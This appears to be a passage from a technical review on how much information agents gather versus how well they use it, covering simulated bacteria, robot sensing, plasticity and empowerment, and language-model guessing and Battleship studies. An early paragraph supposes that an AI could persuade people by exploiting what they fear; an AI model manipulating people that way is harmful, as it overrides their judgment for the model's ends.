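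An agent that learns to ask better questions can gather much more information than it does now, up to the capacity of the channel. A limit calculated from its present information rate may then no longer hold. *E. coli* has less room to improve in this way, because it can change what it senses only by running and tumbling.

The number of bits also doesn't show how much they matter, as in the password lock example. This weakens billjackson7's argument that an AI is unlikely to be able to persuade people almost hypnotically. The argument is that a conversation carries a few hundred bits per second each way, and other influences keep changing people's minds. But at 200 bits per second, an hour of conversation carries up to 720,000 bits, and a single fact about what a person fears might be enough to persuade them. Without an estimate of how many bits it takes to change someone's mind, we can't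 tell from this rate whether such persuasion is possible.

### Taking the signal away

Researchers can test whether an agent depends on a signal by interfering with the signal and measuring how much worse the agent does. In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert used this idea to define semantic information, the part of an agent's information that it needs to survive. To measure it, a researcher scrambles some of the correlations between the agent and its environment and looks for the smallest amount of information that leaves the agent's survival unchanged.

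Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the definition to a simulated bacterium on a ten-by-ten grid. The bacterium seeks a moving source of nutrients and starves after 20 steps without food. At each step it counts the nutrients on its own and neighbouring squares, up to nine, and continues straight ahead unless the count falls or is zero. Brand and colleagues limited how high the bacterium could count instead of scrambling the counts. They measured its information as the transfer entropy from the nutrients' positions to the bacterium's position.

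A bacterium that could count only to three when food was scarce, or to four when there was more, kept at least 90% of its normal survival rate. Survival rose roughly in a straight line with transfer entropy when food was scarcest, but when there was more food it levelled off as transfer entropy increased further.

This kind of test would be easy to run on many artificial agents. For a robot, researchers could replace the camera images from one run with images from another, which would look normal but be unrelated to the robot's surroundings. The test also works for deterministic agents, because performance is measurable even when an information flow is infinite. But it shows only what the agent's present strategy needs. A bacterium that could only ever count to two might have evolved a strategy that worked well within that limit.

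Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, used a similar test on trained agents in seven simulated robot tasks. Each agent planned several actions ahead, so it could continue for a while without sensing. They defined the value of sensory information as

V(s, h) = expected reward with normal sensing − expected reward without sensing for h steps

where s is the state in which sensing stops. After the h steps, the agent senses normally again.

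Most of the agents did just as well when they sensed only every fifth step. In three tasks (fitting a nut over a peg, loading a coffee pod and threading a needle), one look at the start was nearly enough. In one run where the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, the crucial information arrived at step 20. After that, the ball was certain to land in the cup, so further sensing had no value.

The simulations had no randomness, which explains much of this result. An agent that knows the exact state of such a world and the effects of its actions can calculate everything that will happen, so later observations provide no information. Sensing became more valuable when Krishna and colleagues added random movements to a small grid world, and when they made the agent's model of the grid less accurate. In two of the robot tasks, agents with more training or larger networks lost less reward when they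 sensed less often, because stored knowledge had replaced some of their sensing.

The robots may still have needed a lot of information in total, because their first look revealed the complete state of the world without error. Real sensors cannot do this, and real objects slip and bounce in ways that are hard to predict. The policies were trained to sense at every step, so an agent trained to look rarely might do even better with few observations.

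### Plasticity and empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure the information flowing between an agent and its environment without referring to reward. For a particular agent in a particular environment, plasticity is the flow from what the agent senses to what it does, calculated from the full history and added up over time. Empowerment is the flow from the agent's actions to what it senses, and researchers often define it as the largest such flow that any agent of a given kind could achieve. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), the original 2005 definition of empowerment covered only agents that choose a whole series of actions in advance, and later versions allow agents to react.

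Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period can't add up to more information than its observations or its actions can carry, whichever is less, because the two add up to the mutual information between the record of observations and the record of actions. An agent with a high-resolution camera and only two buttons is limited to a total of one bit per step, because each button press carries at most one bit.

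One example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can respond to the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that its own actions haven't already determined. In the rooms between, the more the mouse controls the light, the less the light can influence the mouse.

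This theorem makes the narrow-interface argument exact for both directions at once. However, it limits only information, not success, so an agent with two buttons may still play a two-button game perfectly.

Plasticity is also zero for every agent in a deterministic environment. Suppose a chess program plays an opponent that always answers the same sequence of moves in the same way. The program's own past moves determine everything it sees, so once those moves are known, its observations don't help predict its next move. But the program would probably lose if it could not see the opponent's replies and did not know how the opponent chose them. Chen and colleagues' flows become infinite under determinism because their agent exactly follows a signal that varies unpredictably, whereas the chess program's observations contain no new randomness. In both cases, the size of the flow does not show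 how much the agent needs its sensor.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses written records of agents' behaviour to estimate how much information an action carries about later states of the environment. The estimate measures an agent's control over what happens, not how much it has sensed.

### Information and success in language-model agents

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) measured how many bits language models gathered in a guessing game and how often they won. A model had up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 large cities, which takes 5.32 bits. Another model removed the cities that each answer ruled out, and the researchers calculated the information from the number left. Some models wrote out their reasoning before each question, and some could see the list of cities still possible. Each model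 played 120 games under each set of conditions.

The last column of the table shows the highest success rate possible with the information gathered, calculated by applying the formula from *InfoPO* to 40 cities. These values are not from the study.

| Model | List of cities | Bits gathered | Games won | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Hidden | 4.95 | 8% | 97% |
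| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Hidden | 5.32 | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Visible | 4.80 | 77% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | Hidden | 3.81 | 10% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | Hidden | 5.11 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden | 5.21 | 81% | 99% |

Without reasoning and with the list hidden, Qwen3-8B gathered 93% of the information it needed and won 8% of its games. When it could see the list, it gathered slightly less information but won almost ten times as often. The ratio of games won to the highest number possible is a rough counterpart of use efficiency. For Qwen3-8B with the list hidden, this ratio was about 8% without reasoning and 94% with reasoning.

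The bits in the table measure the information in the answers, not how much of it the guessing model worked out. The model that removed cities may also have made mistakes. The instructions told the guessing model to avoid questions that revealed the target, although it could win only by naming the city, so it may have lost some games by following the instructions too literally. The results show that information and success can differ widely, but they don't show how well current agents perform, because all the models were small and newer models have since overtaken them.

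In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) separated gathering information from using it in a version of the game Battleship. A model could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions about hidden ships and fire up to 40 shots. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, so each answer could provide at most 0.53 bits of information. They added a program that calculated the expected information from several possible questions and picked the question with the most.

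The program raised the information per question by up to 0.227 bits, but the targeting scores of two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers also had a program choose the shots and decide when to ask questions, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. The weaker models therefore struggled mainly with using the answers. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, did not benefit significantly from better questions or shots, and it asked only about eight questions per game, compared with 14 or 15 for the weaker models.

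Some scores expressed in bits do not measure information directly. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) scores messages between language-model agents by comparing results with and without the message, assigning 0.5 bits to a right result, 3 to a partly right one and 6 to a wrong one. High scores occurred both where communication helped and where it did harm, partly because the score leaves out the drawbacks of communicating. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) instead counts how many extra bits someone needs to reconstruct a target, such as a series of chess moves, with an agent's help. Adding tools and other components lowered this number in all five settings tested. But a model with more stored knowledge would also lower it, so the measure does not by itself separate stored knowledge from newly gathered information.

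The connection between two models can also limit their performance. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which one language model summarises documents and another answers questions using only the summary. On questions about medical records, enlarging the summarising model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. On web pages, summaries that carried more information about the original also led to better predictions of text, with an absolute correlation of 0.84.

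The comparison somewhat favours the summarising model, because it started out small while the answering model was already large. The errors give more direct evidence. Of the failed summaries, 33% contained no answer, 30% left out necessary details, and 36% contained a wrong answer. In the first two groups, an answering model that saw only the summary could not recover what was missing. Sending more bits would not by itself have corrected the wrong answers, because the summarising model had misread the document.
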